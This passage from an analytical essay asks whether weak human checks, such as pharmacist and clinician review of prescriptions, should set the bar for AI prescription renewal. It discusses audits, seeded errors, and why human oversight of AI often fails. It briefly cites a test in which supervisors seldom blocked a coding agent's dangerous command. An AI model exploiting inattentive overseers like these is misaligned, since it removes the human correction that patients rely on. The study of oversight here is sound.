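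How the pharmacist delivers the advice may matter too. In *Development and implementation of “Check of Medication Appropriateness” (CMA)*, doctors accepted 129 of 229 recommendations (56%) that pharmacists left as electronic notes. When pharmacists also phoned, doctors accepted 189 of 229 (83%). Pharmacists may have phoned about the more urgent problems, which would exaggerate the benefit of the call.

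Pharmacists also filter out bad alerts before they reach the doctor. Jeong and colleagues mention a study in which this raised the share of valid alerts from 20.1% to 71%. Doctors would have good reason to take the filtered alerts more seriously. But a filter can also discard valid alerts. If a pharmacist received 1,000 alerts, of which 201 were valid, and passed on 200, of which 71% were valid, the doctor would see 142 valid alerts and miss the other 59. A hospital that measured only how often doctors accepted the advice would not detect that loss.

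Some warnings go to the wrong person. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, a Mayo Clinic team examined about 1,500 kinds of pop-up alert, excluding those for drug interactions and allergies. Eleven produced nearly half of all overrides. One of these warned bedside nurses that a patient was not under the right infection precautions, but nurses at the hospital where most of the overrides occurred thought this was the infection control team's job. The team recommended sending the alert silently to infection control only.

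There is little evidence on whether improvements like these last. The Bayview study stopped after five months, and the Mayo team says the long-term effects on alert fatigue and patients still need research. Staff may respond to a redesigned alert partly because it is new, so a hospital should repeat the measurement after a year or two, once they have got used to it.

### Deterring careless work

A check that catches few errors may still deter careless work. The errors it prevents never reach the reviewer, so they don't appear in a catch rate.

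There are hints of such an effect. After a Chinese hospital began auditing inpatient orders before they took effect, the share that failed its rules fell from 23.6% in 2022 to 2.3% in 2024, according to *Evaluation of the implementation effect of pre-audit of inpatient medical orders*. But the programme also included training, work on the rules and efforts to change hospital culture, and there was no comparison hospital. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* cites research in which one category of interaction alert became less common after doctors started using the alert system, possibly because they learned to avoid those drug combinations.

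In both cases the check involved software. So even if deterrence is real, it may only be a reason to have some check, not necessarily a human one. An AI that sends faulty requests back to the doctor might deter carelessness just as well. A check could also make doctors more careless, if they rely on it to catch their mistakes.

In the worked example, doctors let through 160 of 200 unsafe requests and the AI lets through 80. If replacing the doctors made prescribing more careless, the number of unsafe requests would have to double, to 400, before the AI also let through 160. To test whether prescribing does become more careless, a health service could announce the change in only some clinics, chosen at random, then count the faults in requests at all the clinics before anyone reviews them.

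### The power to stop a case

A reviewer who seldom intervenes may still be the only person able to halt a bad decision, but that power is of little use on its own. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues: the overseer needs the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions (which an exhausted person may lack) and the motivation to do the job properly.

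Pharmacists who meet all four can influence what doctors prescribe. In the hospital where prescribers overrode 88.2% of very severe alerts, pharmacists reviewed many of those overrides and recommended a change in 3.2%. Doctors accepted 79.2% of the recommendations, or about 25 changes for every 1,000 overrides reviewed. They had declined to make these changes when the software warned them. By contrast, the pharmacists in the covert test with a child's faulty prescription had the right to ring the doctor, but none did.

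An organisation can keep this power without reviewing every case. Utah's pharmacists, for example, can send a renewal back to a doctor without approving the AI's reasoning every time. A hospital could measure how much formal authority adds by giving all its reviewers the same seeded errors but letting only half of them block an order. The others could only send the doctor a note. If both groups noticed the same number of errors, any difference in the number they stopped would be due to the authority to block.

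### The rare disaster

An average catch rate can hide the cases that matter most. A pharmacist's single phone call stopped an insulin order of 984 units, and that catch alone may have justified months of dull checking.

In the worked example, the AI catches 80 more unsafe requests than the doctors. If 2.6% of those would have injured somebody, the AI prevents about two more injuries. But if the doctors would also have caught one fatal error that the AI missed, many people would prefer the doctors despite their much lower catch rate, because they would think one death worse than two injuries that would probably be treatable. So it can be right to keep a weak check even when the AI does much better on average.

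But someone has to show that humans do catch the disasters. Research on rare targets suggests the opposite, since people become less likely to report a fault as faults become rarer. An enormous overdose may be an exception because it is easy to notice, but a fixed dose limit in the software would stop that error every time.

Waiting for real disasters would take too long. Even in a hospital as large as the one in Houston, a fault that occurs once in 100,000 orders would turn up only about 19 times a year, and nobody would know about some of the ones the hospital missed. With seeded errors, about 60 cases for the AI and 60 for the humans would usually be enough to tell a catch rate of 90% from one of 70%. A harder problem is that testers can seed only the serious errors they have thought of. Human reviewers may be most valuable for catching errors nobody has thought of, which is a reason to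 keep some people reading cases even where the AI does better on every test.

### One error repeated for every patient

A different objection to using a weak human check as the bar for an AI is that an AI can repeat the same mistake thousands of times, while individual reviewers make different mistakes.

Suppose 100 patients take the same dangerous combination of drugs, and ten doctors look after ten patients each. Each doctor has a 40% chance of not knowing about the danger. If the doctors' knowledge is independent, 40 patients go unprotected on average, and the chance that all 100 go unprotected is about one in 10,000. If a single AI with the same 40% chance of not knowing replaces the doctors, 40 patients still go unprotected on average, but in any given case either all 100 do or none do.

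For patients who renew their prescriptions again and again, the average is not the same. A patient who sees a different doctor at each of four renewals has only a 2.6% chance that all four miss the danger. With the AI the chance remains 40%, because it makes the same mistake each time. (It would also be 40% with one doctor who never learned about the combination.)

Human errors aren't fully independent either, because doctors share training and software. Bayview's alerts came from First DataBank, one of the main suppliers of drug information in the United States, so a gap in its database could affect many hospitals at once.

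The Mayo alerts show how far a machine's mistake can spread. One pop-up, about medicines that nobody had verified on admission, appeared 303,166 times in six months, and staff took no action 99% of the time. No individual could interrupt colleagues that often. But a repeated error is also easier to correct, because changing one rule fixes it everywhere, whereas gaps that differ from doctor to doctor have to be corrected separately.

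The size of this risk therefore depends on how soon somebody notices. If 1% of an AI's approvals share a flaw, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one flawed approval. If reviewers recognise the flaw only half the time, they need a sample of about 600 to have the same chance of catching it. An organisation could introduce an AI to a few clinics, finish such an audit before expanding, and repeat it after every significant update. It should also ask how many patients the AI's worst plausible mistake could affect, which a comparison of average catch rates doesn't show.

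### A person to watch the AI

If people rarely caught faults in the original check, there is little reason to expect them to do better when they review an AI's decisions, even though human oversight is the usual response to worries about an AI.

Ben Green's 2022 study, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies. Green concluded that people are largely unable to do what the policies ask of them, and that requiring a human overseer can make a flawed system seem legitimate. He proposed that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to show that the algorithm is suitable and that the planned oversight works. Green studied government decisions, but the principle applies equally to a hospital.

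Recent experiments support the concern. In Anthropic's seeded test, people supervising a coding agent refused the dangerous command only 13.6% of the time, and about 5% late in a long session. In *Looks Fine to Me*, about half the planted defects remained even in the second round.

In the worked example, the AI approves 9,586 requests, of which 80 are unsafe. A person who reviewed them all would find about 11 of the unsafe ones at a catch rate of 13.6%, or four at 5%. At a minute per request, the review would take 160 hours, or nearly 15 hours per catch at the higher rate. Both catch rates come from programming, so they are only a rough guide to what a doctor would do.

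Improving the AI can make the watcher's job harder. When doctors reviewed every request themselves, one in 50 was unsafe. Among the requests the AI has approved, one in 120 is unsafe, so the watcher has even more reason to expect the next one to be fine. A health service should therefore judge the AI as if nobody were watching it, and credit the watcher only with catches the service has measured.

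The watcher may still get the blame. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, argues that the person closest to an automated system can end up taking the blame for its failures despite having had little control over it. In her 2019 article of the same name, she calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Utah's agreement with Doctronic guards against one form of this by protecting doctors from state discipline when they merely lend their names to a renewal. That is fair to the doctors, but somebody else then has to answer for the AI's mistakes.

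Better-designed oversight might catch more. Faas and colleagues ran four workshops in which small groups of psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI that had graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak and look for points it had wrongly awarded, or to focus on borderline cases. The workshops gathered opinions and designs, so they don't show that these strategies find more errors.

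Targeted checking would also miss any mistake that neither the AI nor its overseers expected. If the AI confidently renewed ramipril for the patient with high potassium, her case wouldn't look borderline. Overseers who target the AI's known weaknesses should therefore also check some cases chosen at random.
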